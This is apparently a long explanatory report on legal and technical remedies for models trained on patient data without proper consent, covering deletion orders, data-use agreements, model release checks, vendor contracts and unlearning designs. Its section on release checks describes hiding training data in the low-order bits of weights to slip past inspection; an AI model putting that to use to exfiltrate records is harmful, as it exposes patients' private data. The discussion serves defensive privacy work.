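On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained "on the table". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, contrast this with Lina Khan's time as chair, when such remedies were common. They also note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. The FTC showed related caution when it set aside its 2024 order against the AI writing company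 Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* links that decision to the Trump administration's policy of removing barriers to AI.

The Commission still orders companies to delete data. Under a 2025 settlement, the toy maker Apitor must delete children's information it collected without parental consent, according to Perkins Coie. A December 2025 order requires Illuminate Education to delete student data it no longer needs, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. US law still allows model deletion orders, but a company that trains on data it shouldn't have used is less likely to face one than in 2023.

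### How close the orders come to patient records

Among the FTC cases described here, Kurbo involved the data most like medical records, because children entered their weight, food and exercise. Rite Aid is a pharmacy, but the order concerned images of shoppers, not prescriptions. *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026) reports a July 2026 suit alleging that the telehealth company illegally shared patients' health data with advertisers. The company called the claims "baseless". The alleged privacy violation does not involve training a model.

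The FTC's general powers over unfair and deceptive practices mostly don't extend to non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals. The FTC could more easily order a for-profit vendor to delete a model trained on such a hospital's letters than order the hospital to do so. HHS enforces HIPAA against both, but it usually settles cases in return for a payment and a plan to correct the organisation's practices.

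### Korea's order against Alipay

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the destruction of a scoring model in January 2025. Apple had the payment company Alipay score each customer of the payment app Kakao Pay on how likely they were to have enough money for their App Store purchases. According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on some 16 million users, including account balances and recent payments, on three occasions in 2018 to build the model. It then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, eventually covering about 40 million people, including Android users, who did not need an App Store score.

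The regulator fined Kakao Pay about 5.97 billion won ($4.2 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the model to address the "root cause" of the violations. It did so even though Kakao Pay had encrypted or scrambled identifiers such as telephone numbers before sending them.

Kakao Pay challenged the penalties against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found users had consented to identification, authentication and billing, but had not given specific and clear consent to the scoring. A patient who agreed to diabetes research could argue in much the same way that their consent did not cover a general drafting tool.

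According to *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍* (박, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, the court also held that the 24 kinds of information Kakao Pay sent and the scores Alipay calculated from them were conceptually separate but the same in substance. This supports the idea that restrictions on data can extend to what a company derives from the data. But the finding would not automatically cover a model's weights, because they usually don't describe one identified customer as a score does.

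Kakao Pay insists that it lawfully outsourced the work to Alipay, and it appealed on 24 June (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). The lawsuit concerns the sanctions on Kakao Pay, so it has not tested whether destroying Alipay's model was proportionate.

### Three situations in the European board's opinion

An analysis published by the IAPP after the Korean decision found that European regulators had so far concentrated on the underlying data instead of models. According to the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models, a regulator can respond to unlawful training by fining the developer, temporarily limiting the processing or ordering the erasure of the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, it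 may consider whether the developer could fix the problem in another way, such as retraining.

The opinion then considers how unlawful training affects later use of the model. In one situation, the weights still contain personal data and the organisation that trained the model keeps using it. If our hospital did this, the regulator would have to decide from the facts whether training and daily use were separate activities with separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal ground for the training affected the use. If a private hospital relied on its legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training would count against it when the regulator weighed those interests against the patients'.

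If another hospital obtains the same weights and uses them on its own wards, the EDPB expects it to check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, in as much depth as the risks to patients require. The hospital should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If it skipped these checks, it could not excuse itself just by saying that someone else trained the model. But the opinion does not say that the hospital must always stop using the model if the checks reveal a problem.

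If, however, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the unlawful training does not make the use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to new patient details that doctors type into the model, but the unlawful training does not affect whether processing those details is lawful.

### Whether anonymising the model rewards the breach

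A developer could exploit this by training on records it has no right to use, then making the weights anonymous while keeping everything useful the model learned. The patients would lose their GDPR claim against the use they had refused. An order worded like the FTC's would still cover the model, because the developer used the patients' records to build it.

The EDPB's position follows from the GDPR's scope, which is personal data. It also leaves regulators free to act against the original training and against the anonymisation. The developer must prove that the model is anonymous, which would be hard for a model fine-tuned on discharge letters. It remains unclear whether a regulator acting against the training could still order the destruction of a model that had since become anonymous. The opinion mentions erasing models among the remedies for unlawful training, but the GDPR's express power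 to order erasure refers to personal data.

If regulators can't do so, everything depends on the fines. Suppose an anonymous model is worth $V$ to its developer, and a regulator detects the breach with probability $p$. A fine $F$ removes the expected profit only if

$$pF \ge V, \quad \text{or} \quad F \ge \frac{V}{p}$$

For a model worth €3 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least €15 million. If the regulator could also destroy the model before the developer earned anything from it, the necessary fine would fall to $V(1-p)/p$, or €12 million, because the developer would keep the model's value only if it wasn't caught. Deletion alone would not be enough, because the developer would still keep the model four times out of five. Regulators also often act late. Alipay had received daily data for almost five years, and Clarifai deleted its models more than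 a decade after it sought the photos.

The objection is therefore right about the incentive, but deleting models would only partly remove it. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a regulator could in principle set one large enough to deter many private developers. But the GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies, including public hospitals. Where a country doesn't allow such fines, a power to stop the use of the model matters more.

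### Choosing a proportionate remedy

Suppose a software error at the hospital put 12 letters into the training set against the patients' terms, and the other 39,988 were included lawfully. Destroying the model and forbidding a replacement would penalise everyone for a breach affecting 12 people. The hospital can cheaply retrain without those letters and should then destroy the old weights. A fine would make sense only if the hospital had been careless or had hidden the mistake.

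If 30,000 of the letters were unlawful, the hospital could retrain on only the remaining 10,000 and might get a noticeably worse model. It can't fairly complain, because the lost quality came from records it had no right to use. In the Kakao Pay case, the unlawful transfers had supplied the data for the whole model, so there was little left to retrain on, and an order to retrain would have amounted to an order to delete.

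The developer of a large base model has a stronger case for a remedy short of deletion, because deletion would destroy months of work and take the model away from every hospital that had built on it. If a few hundred patients' letters were in the training data by accident, a regulator could reasonably accept restrictions on access and blocked outputs until the developer trains the next version without the letters. That remedy is harder to justify if the weights are public and testers can extract the letters.

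Deletion can also harm people who had no part in the unlawful use. Suppose 20 hospitals use a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a regulator finds that a tenth of its training records were used unlawfully. If nurses have come to depend on the warnings, switching the model off overnight could delay treatment. The regulator should ask for evidence of that risk, because the developer has an incentive to call its product indispensable. If the evidence is good, the regulator could immediately forbid new copies and sales, restrict the model to the wards already using it, and set a date by which the developer must replace it or the hospitals must return to scoring patients' vital signs by hand.

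Such an exception should end on that date, and the developer should not profit from the model in the meantime. Otherwise developers would have a reason to get a model into emergency care before anyone examined its training data.

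## Data agreements that treat weights as data

A deletion order comes only after someone has built the model. An organisation that holds patient data can act earlier, by refusing to release the data until the recipient agrees that any model trained on them falls under the same restrictions as the data. The organisation then doesn't have to prove that the weights contain personal data, because the recipient has already agreed to the restrictions. Several large holders of health data do this, but they differ on what they restrict.

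### The NIH notice on genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs databases of human genomes that only approved researchers may use. When researchers deposit a study's data, their institution states what the participants agreed to, and the data carry a matching label, such as research on diabetes only. A committee compares each access request with that label. The requesting researcher's institution then signs a Data Use Certification, which forbids passing on the data or any *data derivative*, a product of the data that the agreement restricts in the same way. Summary results of the kind normally published are exempt.

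NIH applied this agreement to AI in a March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. NIH considers generative models that approved users develop from the data, "including model parameters", to be data derivatives. Researchers may train such models if NIH has approved the use, but may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the weights after the project closes, although they can ask to renew an expiring project. Pasting the data into a public chatbot breaks the agreement.

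Suppose the woman in the example gave a blood sample to a diabetes study, and her genome is in one of these databases. A team approved for diabetes research trains a model that generates realistic genomes. A company that wants the weights for an ancestry test would first have to become an approved user, and the committee should refuse, because ancestry testing is not diabetes research. The team must delete the model when its project ends. Her consent would therefore limit who may have the weights and for how long, even if nobody could recover her genome from them.

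NIH's stated reason for the rule is that sharing or keeping a generative model may disclose the data used to train it. That risk is more serious for genomes than for most records, since people can't change their genomes after a leak. The rule requires no test for leakage, which makes it simple to apply but stricter than its stated reason requires, because it also covers models that leak nothing. The notice covers generative models, but NIH doesn't specify in it whether a model that only outputs a person's risk of diabetes is also a data derivative.

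### The consultation and the draft policy

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the limits as a temporary pause and said NIH would issue guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. NIH asked the public how serious the risk of leakage was and which privacy techniques or other measures could reduce it. It did not ask whether models should be used only for the purposes participants had accepted. If NIH lifts the pause for models that pass a leakage test, the participants' terms may stop applying to those weights.

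There is a good case for the pause because nobody can recall published weights, so waiting for better tests does less harm than releasing a model that turns out to leak. But the pause harms other scientists, who can't check a published result if the model behind it no longer exists. Teams without access to an existing model must also train their own, often with public money. Renewing a project helps only the original team and its approved collaborators.

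In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy on which kinds of human data need controlled access, along with changes to its genomic rules (NIH, 2025). The draft proposes no rule for generative models. Its closest parallel concerns *imputation servers*, which fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. On the server that NIH describes, users upload their own data and receive encrypted results but never the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days.

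NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to run such servers. The servers would have to protect the underlying data from disclosure and known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and be funded or operated by a federal agency. Outsiders could query a generative model the same way, while its weights stay on the server.

The draft drew 142 submissions. The first two in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* object to the cost of the security standards. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in poorly funded settings could not readily meet the standards, and that this prevents data sharing in practice. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. That would let other scientists check a model without NIH having to release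 the model's weights.

In April 2026, NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) revised the terms for people who build software for its databases or maintain them. These developers may not sell data derivatives or pass them to anyone outside the approved work, and must destroy them when the work ends. The terms don't mention models, but after the 2025 notice a developer could hardly assume that models are exempt. As of December 2026, NIH does not appear to have issued the guidance it promised, so the temporary pause has apparently lasted 20 months.

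### PhysioNet's terms for MIMIC

PhysioNet, a data repository run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes MIMIC, the de-identified records of patients at a Boston hospital. Users must complete training and sign an agreement not to share the records or try to identify anyone. In its guidance, PhysioNet tells users to treat models trained on MIMIC as containing sensitive information and, if they want to share a model, to do so through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the records.

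This answers the main scientific objection to NIH's rule, because the model can outlast the project and other approved researchers can test it. Clinical-T5, a language model trained on MIMIC notes, was released this way. But ClinicalBERT, an earlier model trained on about two million MIMIC notes, has been on public websites since 2019, and anyone can download it without signing PhysioNet's agreement.

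PhysioNet's terms also don't include limits set by individual patients. The agreement protects patients' confidentiality and restricts use to research, but the hospital's ethics board waived consent for MIMIC, so patients had no form on which to limit use to, for example, diabetes research.

### UK Biobank's rules and the data for sale in 2026

UK Biobank lets researchers share some models outside its approved circle. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the weights they derive from participants' data but must return them to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other approved researchers. They may also give the trained model to third parties on terms of their choosing, unless it could do one of the following:

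- retrieve all or part of a participant's actual data
- generate equivalent records about individuals, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its user something comparable to working with the participants' data

UK Biobank treats sharing such a model as equivalent to giving direct access to the data, which its agreement forbids. Read literally, the second condition covers Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model trained on UK Biobank records, because it can generate invented health histories. Sharing a model that only outlines tumours on brain scans would probably be allowed.

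UK Biobank's rule is based on what a model can do, which makes it more precise than NIH's approach. But UK Biobank lets the researcher who wants to share the model decide whether it passes, and does not require an independent test. A researcher under pressure to publish may underestimate the risk, and few medical researchers know how to attack their own models.

UK Biobank had relied heavily on researchers' promises, as events in 2026 showed. Its standard transfer agreement (UK Biobank, 2022) forbids researchers to supply the data to anyone else. If they breach it, the charity can end the agreement at once and demand the data back. In April 2026 someone noticed participants' coded data for sale on a Chinese online marketplace, and the charity then found two more listings.

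According to an oversight committee's report from UK Biobank (2026), in two of the three cases people who were not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account. In all three, the people involved altered the data and exported them from UK Biobank's online research platform, which did not screen what researchers took out. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It barred the institutions concerned and closed the platform.

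The stolen data were tables, but a file of model weights could have been taken the same way. In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank announced a phased reopening from September 2026, with no downloads at first, limited manual checks of results later that year and automated checks by early 2027. The committee also recommended audits, which the transfer agreement allows, to check whether researchers had deleted data from finished projects.

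### What a release check tests

Staff of a secure data environment normally inspect results before researchers may take them out. In a table, they look for small counts, because an entry such as "one patient aged 94 with HIV" may identify someone. They can't check a file of model weights this way. The British project GRAIMATTER published recommendations in 2022 on releasing trained models from such environments. Another British project, SACRO, followed with software that runs tests and reports the results to the staff, who decide what to release.

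The checker first looks at the type of model, since some types store patient records in the model file. A support vector machine, for example, classifies a new patient by comparing her with selected patients from the training data, so its file has to include their records. Releasing the model would release those records, even if the model resisted attacks through queries.

The checker next examines the model's structure. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into final groups, called leaves, and stores the outcome for each leaf. If a leaf contains only one patient, a woman over 80 with a rare disorder, and its stored readmission rate is 100%, the file reveals that she went back to hospital. The checker can require at least ten patients in every leaf. For a neural network, which has no leaves, a warning sign is having far more weights than training records.

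The checker then attacks the model, usually with membership inference. Besides the attack's average score, a careful checker measures how many training records it identifies when it wrongly flags very few others. Suppose it flags 1% of records from outside the training set and 4% of those inside. Its average score may be close to that of guessing, but if the model was trained on 40,000 letters, the attack has correctly flagged 1,600 of them, four times as many as it would by chance. GRAIMATTER recommended that researchers say at the start of a project if they want to export a model, so that staff can hold back some records for this comparison.

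None of these tests reliably catches a researcher who deliberately hides data in the weights. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that this can be done. Changing the last binary digit of each weight barely affects a model's answers, and in a model with 8 billion weights those digits can store a gigabyte. The hospital's 40,000 letters would take up about a tenth of that. The altered model would behave normally under attack. Staff could wipe the hidden text by rounding the weights before release, or they could run the training code themselves, but they would have to suspect the problem first.

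Some environments therefore release no models at all. UK LLC, which holds linked data from long-running British population studies, does not let researchers take models out or bring them in. It still accepted requests to bring models in as of December 2025 but had stopped by May 2026. A team cannot fine-tune an open-weight language model there because it cannot bring in the base weights. UK LLC says it will keep the policy under review and expects to widen what researchers may bring in. Foresight's weights also remain inside NHS England's environment.

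| Data holder | Who may receive the weights | After the project ends |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (generative models) | Collaborators who are approved users | Researchers must delete them |
| PhysioNet (MIMIC) | Users who sign the same agreement | They may stay on PhysioNet |
| UK Biobank | Anyone, unless the model can reproduce or imitate individual records | Researchers must return a copy |
| UK LLC | Nobody outside the environment | They stay inside |

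Release checks were also designed mainly for models that predict an outcome from a table. A language model fine-tuned on letters can leak its training data in many more ways, because an attacker can give it any prompt. A hospital that used these checks on its letter-drafting model would have to add the extraction tests that researchers have used on clinical text.

### Who is bound, and who can enforce it

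A contract binds only the people who made it. If the hospital's vendor promises not to pass on the weights and then sells them to a clinic, the hospital can sue the vendor for breaking the contract, but not the clinic, which never agreed to it. The hospital may still have another claim against the clinic if the clinic knew about the promise and encouraged the vendor to break it, or if the weights count as a trade secret. A claim against a clinic that bought the model in good faith is much harder to win.

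Data holders try to close this gap by requiring each recipient to bind the next by contract. Under NIH's terms, a developer who works with an outside company must put the same terms into a contract with it, and NIH must approve the company before it gets the data. This works as long as every recipient complies, but if one of them posts the weights on a public website, the contracts don't bind the people who download them.

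A licence attached to public weights is a weak substitute for a signed agreement. *BrainSegFounder*, a set of models trained partly on UK Biobank's brain scans, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with UK Biobank's transfer agreement named as its licence. UK Biobank wrote that agreement for institutions it had approved. It is unclear what the agreement requires of someone who downloads the weights but has never dealt with UK Biobank, or whether that person has agreed to anything. Even a well-drafted licence would only give someone a right to sue, and the data holder would first have to find out who had a copy.

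The patient is usually not a party to the agreement between the hospital and the vendor, so she could not sue the vendor for breaking it unless the law treated her as someone the contract was meant to benefit. English law allows such claims if the contract says so or if a term is meant to benefit an identifiable group, but companies routinely exclude them. American courts also recognise intended beneficiaries, though a patient would have to show that the hospital and vendor meant to give her such a right. Otherwise she depends on the hospital to enforce the agreement, and it may not want a public dispute with its own supplier.

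The parties can choose to give patients the right to enforce the agreement. The European Commission's standard contract for sending personal data outside the EU lets the people described in the data enforce most of its terms. A hospital could likewise let any patient whose letter was in the training set demand that the vendor keep to the permitted uses. The vendor would probably object to facing 40,000 possible claimants. The hospital could meet that objection by letting patients seek court orders to stop a forbidden use, but not damages.

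### Distilled models and synthetic records

A vendor can also get much of what the hospital's model learned without copying its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. The vendor could use the hospital's model to generate 100,000 invented discharge letters, then train a new model on them. The new model is not trained on any real letters, so a contract that restricts only "the model" and "the data" may not cover it.

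Distillation can pass on private details too. If the first model writes a memorized sentence about the woman once in every 100,000 letters, there is a 63% chance that a set of 100,000 invented letters includes it at least once. The second model would be less likely to repeat the sentence, because it would be so rare in the training data. Most of the first model's general skill would carry over. A second version of Delphi-2M, trained entirely on health histories that the first had invented, predicted real patients' diseases almost as well.

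NIH's notice does not mention distillation. The broadest reading of "data derivative" would cover the second model, because everything it learned about genomes came from the controlled data. NIH's developer terms partly support this reading, because they list imputed datasets as derivatives, and some of the values in those datasets are estimated by a statistical method. By that logic, synthetic genomes are also derivatives, and a model trained on them is derived from those derivatives.

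It is hard to decide which derived products an agreement should cover. Nobody would want NIH's agreement to cover a textbook because its author learned something from the second model. UK Biobank's test suggests a workable limit, because it depends on what a product can do rather than what it was derived from. A synthetic dataset detailed enough to replace the real one would stay restricted, while a published average would not. But this limit protects the data holder's control over access more than the patient's control over how the data is used. A distilled model that only scored insurance applicants might be left unrestricted, although many patients would refuse that use.

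### Clauses for the hospital and its vendor

The hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty in its contract with the vendor. The most important part is the definition of restricted material, which should include the letters, any weights or adapter trained on them, any synthetic letters the model generates for training, and any further model trained on the model's outputs. The definition needs an exception for the draft letters that doctors check and sign, because these would be ordinary medical records.

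*Training rights* should allow one use, such as training a model that drafts letters for this hospital. The contract should forbid the vendor from using the letters, the model's outputs or doctors' corrections to improve its other products. An American hospital should also strike out any clause that lets the vendor de-identify the letters for its own purposes. These terms cannot extend a patient's consent to uses the patient did not agree to.

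*Ownership of the weights* matters less than it may seem, because a data holder can control who gets a copy without owning them. UK Biobank does this and leaves ownership with the researcher. It also isn't settled whether anyone can hold copyright in a file of numbers that software produced. The hospital should still claim whatever rights exist in the part trained on its letters, and the contract should separately state who may copy, run or alter that part. If the vendor trains an adapter, the hospital can own the adapter and the vendor can keep its base model.

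The *return or destruction* clause can follow NIH's developer terms, which require the destruction of all copies, versions and derivatives in any format. HIPAA already requires vendors' contracts to provide for the return or destruction of protected health information when the work ends, if feasible. But a vendor could argue that weights aren't protected health information, or that removing one hospital's letters from a shared model isn't feasible. The contract should therefore name weights and forbid the vendor from training the same set on both the hospital's letters and other customers'. The hospital should receive a working copy of the weights before the vendor deletes its own, or it will lose its drafting tool when the contract ends.

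*Evidence of compliance* is the hardest clause to write, because a vendor can sign a certificate of deletion and keep a copy. The hospital should require the right to send an auditor and a log of every training run that records the letters used and a digital fingerprint of the resulting weights. NIH gives developers 24 hours to report a breach and three business days to follow with a written account, and a vendor could meet the same deadlines. The hospital should also secure the right, which NIH has, to ask a court for an order to stop a breach, since the hospital might struggle to prove that a misused model had caused it financial loss.

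The hospital can also mark its data before training, for example by adding 20 letters about invented patients, each containing a random string of numbers that appears nowhere else. If one of the vendor's other products later completes those strings, the vendor has almost certainly used the letters, or something derived from them, outside the contract. If the strings never appear, the hospital can conclude little, because a distilled model would probably lose them while keeping most of the original model's skill.

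## Building models so that withdrawal can be honoured

A contract can oblige a vendor to remove a patient's letter from its model, but the vendor can do this efficiently and reliably only if it planned for removal before training. Some designs reduce how much the hospital must retrain after a withdrawal. Others let the hospital restrict a model to the purposes patients accepted, or limit how much any one patient's data can affect the weights.

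### Retraining an adapter

The simplest plan is to store everything learned from the letters in one adapter. When the woman withdraws, the hospital retrains the adapter from the original base model on the other 39,999 letters, which removes her letter's influence exactly. This takes one fine-tuning run, at less than an hour of computing per pass, plus the safety checks.

The hospital can shorten retraining by dividing the letters among several adapters. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this with about a million pages from 21 websites, training one adapter per site. When they removed pages, they had to retrain only the affected adapter, which held less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model. This took as little as one-eightieth of the computing needed to fine-tune on all the pages.

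To check the removal, they gave the model the first half of a removed page and measured its *perplexity* on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With Mistral 7B as the base, perplexity rose from 1.4 before removal to 15.4 afterwards, so the model could no longer complete the page from memory.

The hospital also has to check the software that chooses an adapter for each request. Fleshman and colleagues fitted theirs to sample documents from each group. If the hospital did the same and the woman's letter were one of the samples, it would have to refit the software too, though this is quick.

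### One adapter for each purpose

Separate adapters can also enforce limits on use, which companies already want for their internal secrets. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn that access rules can break down completely when a company fine-tunes one model on restricted files and lets staff with different permissions query it. According to *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), their remedy divides the data into domains, which are groups of records that require the same credentials. A hospital could group letters by consent scope in the same way.

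Grouping letters by every combination of terms soon becomes unmanageable. A form with three yes-or-no choices produces seven combinations that permit something, and a form with ten produces 1,023. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that separate adapters require more resources as the number of roles grows. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici add that separate models for each access level may perform poorly because each has less training data.

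The hospital can avoid most of this by training one adapter per purpose, on every letter whose terms allow that purpose. If it had adapters for diabetes research, other research and letter drafting, it would use the woman's letter to train only the first. If a patient had accepted all three purposes, the hospital would have to retrain all three adapters when she withdrew. It would also have to retrain the adapters on a schedule to drop letters whose consent period had ended.

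When someone sends a request, the software must first rule out the adapters that the request may not use, then pick the most suitable of the rest. In the *AdapterSwap* tests, the software chose the right adapter for 69% to 81% of documents, depending on the base model. If the hospital checks permission first, a wrong choice produces a worse letter but does not break anyone's terms. *AC-LoRA* also selects adapters by the user's permissions and by how closely each adapter matches the question. The idea has also reached ordinary business software. IBM Developer describes a system in which access policies determine which adapters each user can activate.

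These systems mostly check who is requesting the data, but the woman's limit concerns the purpose of the request. A doctor who treats patients and also studies diabetes has a legitimate login for both jobs. The hospital can require the doctor to state a purpose and can audit a sample of requests, but the software can't verify that the stated purpose is true.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) accept a similar limit in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*. Their system uses a secret key to unlock an adapter that may reveal private details, and it sends requests without a valid key to an adapter that hides those details. It chose the correct adapter every time in their tests, which used emails, court cases and reviews instead of medical records. But they treat misuse by authorised insiders as out of scope, and a stolen key works until someone revokes it. The protective adapter is also trained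 on the private documents, with identifying details masked, so it would not satisfy a patient who had refused any training on their records.

Purpose limits of this kind last only while the hospital controls the files, because anyone who copies the diabetes adapter can use it for any purpose.

### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed after each withdrawal. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the records into equal shards and trains a separate model on each. The models share nothing during training, and the system then combines their answers, for example by a vote. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data.

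With 20 shards, the hospital would put 2,000 letters in each, and one withdrawal would mean retraining about 5% of the system. Withdrawals that arrive together save less. If $K$ patients at random withdraw from $S$ shards, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected number of affected shards is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)$$

With 20 shards, a batch of 10 withdrawals affects about 8 shards, and a batch of 60 affects about 19. Sharding therefore saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards, as Bourtoule and colleagues found.

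The same formula shows why all of a patient's notes must go into one shard. If the hospital scattered one patient's ten notes at random across the 20 shards, her withdrawal alone would affect about 8 of them.

Within each shard, the developer can add the records in slices and save the weights before adding each slice. If the woman's letter is in the fourth slice, retraining can start from the weights saved after the third. Slicing alone makes retraining for a single request at most 1.5 times as fast on average, and the developer has to store all the saved versions.

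How much accuracy SISA loses depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it processed 8 removals from a dataset of shop purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA processed 39 removals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The system's five best guesses also included the right category less often, a drop of 19.45 percentage points.

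Each shard of ImageNet held too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures largely solved this problem. In a test with 10 shards and 100 categories, splitting the data then lowered accuracy by about four percentage points when only the model's first guess counted, and by less than one when any of its top five did. A hospital's adapters would also start from a capable base model, so this result is more relevant. But a letter-drafting system with 20 adapters would have to run the model about 20 times for every token and combine the results, which would make each draft slow and expensive.

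Retraining even one shard can also interrupt a service. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) avoid some of these interruptions by training adapter weights in different layers of the model on successive slices. The first set of weights is trained on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If the woman's letter is in slice 4 of 5, the hospital can immediately switch off the sets trained on it and keep using the first three. A withdrawal from slice 1 would disable every set, so the researchers train several versions with the slices in different orders and use whichever has lost least. The hospital would have to do that extra training in advance.

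Sharding guarantees exact removal only if people's requests do not depend on the models that the developer has released, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Patients may well break this condition by withdrawing because a model revealed something about them. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests with a modified scheme in which the developer selects the shards independently of one another.

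### Modules that a data owner can remove

A group of hospitals might want to share a model without pooling their letters. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model designed for this kind of sharing. It is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains several modules and a component called a router selects which of them process each token. Each data owner copies a module from a shared public model and trains the copy on its own data, while the public model stays frozen. The owner then contributes the trained module and a list of numbers that the router uses to match text to that module. If the owner later leaves, the operator deletes both, and the model runs without them.

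Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The full model had 37 billion weights. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model and 10.1% over earlier ways of merging separately trained models. The 41% looks high, because the average score in their full test rose from 42.4 to 52.4, about 24%. The 10.1% matches the average scores. In a smaller test, the design scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data combined, using about twice the computing, scored 51.5.

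When the developers removed the news module, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Developers can improve the router by tuning it after they combine the modules, but its settings for the remaining modules may then reflect the one that was removed. Strict removal might therefore also require repeating that tuning, which the hospitals could do with only public data.

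A module can still leak its owner's data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents from one owner's dataset, with ten attempts each, and recovered near-copies of 0.7% of the documents. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on that dataset alone and 0.1% for a model that had never seen it. Shi and colleagues advise owners of private data to add differential privacy.

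This design suits a hospital that withdraws from a joint project, or a community whose records have their own module. It helps a single patient much less, because it removes a whole dataset at a time. To honour the woman's withdrawal, her hospital would have to retrain its module without her letter, or remove the module and lose what it had learned from everyone else.

### Looking letters up instead of training on them

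With a retrieval system, the hospital can delete the woman's letter from the store and its entry from the search index. It can also label every letter with its consent terms, so that the software skips hers unless the request is for diabetes research. If she changes her terms, the new ones can apply from the next query without a training run.

Copies of a patient's letter can survive in prompt histories and drafts after she withdraws consent. If a researcher's question brought up a passage from the letter in May and she withdrew in June, the passage may still be in the prompt history. If the hospital later fine-tunes a model on those histories, or on drafts that quoted the letter, her text will enter the weights. The hospital can reduce this risk by logging document numbers instead of text, deleting the histories after a short period, and applying the same consent check to any training data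 it takes from them.

Retrieval can't replace everything that fine-tuning does. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a model can read only a limited amount of retrieved text, tends to give more weight to what comes first and last, and responds more slowly as the input grows. They trained their adapters on an average of more than 50 million tokens each. Models accept longer inputs now than in 2024, but reading thousands of old letters before each draft would still be wasteful.

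A retrieval system also puts real passages into the model's input, and the model can then repeat them word for word in its answer. So when a doctor drafts a letter, the hospital should let the software search only that patient's records. The model could learn the hospital's preferred format from a template and a few invented letters. If that worked well enough, the hospital would not need to train on any patient's letter.

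### Differential privacy for a whole patient

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $O$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

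A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including the woman's letter can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. If training without her letter had a 1% chance of producing a model that attributes a rare disorder to her, training with it would have at most about a 2.7% chance.

If a letter's gradient exceeds a fixed length, the software shrinks it so that no single letter can change the weights too much in one step. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights.

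The definition protects whatever the developer counts as one record. If that is a single note, a patient with ten notes gets much weaker protection. Removing her notes one at a time multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$ each time, so a limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ per note becomes 10 for the patient. The factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000, which in practice guarantees nothing. The allowance for failure grows as well:

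$$\delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{9\varepsilon})$$

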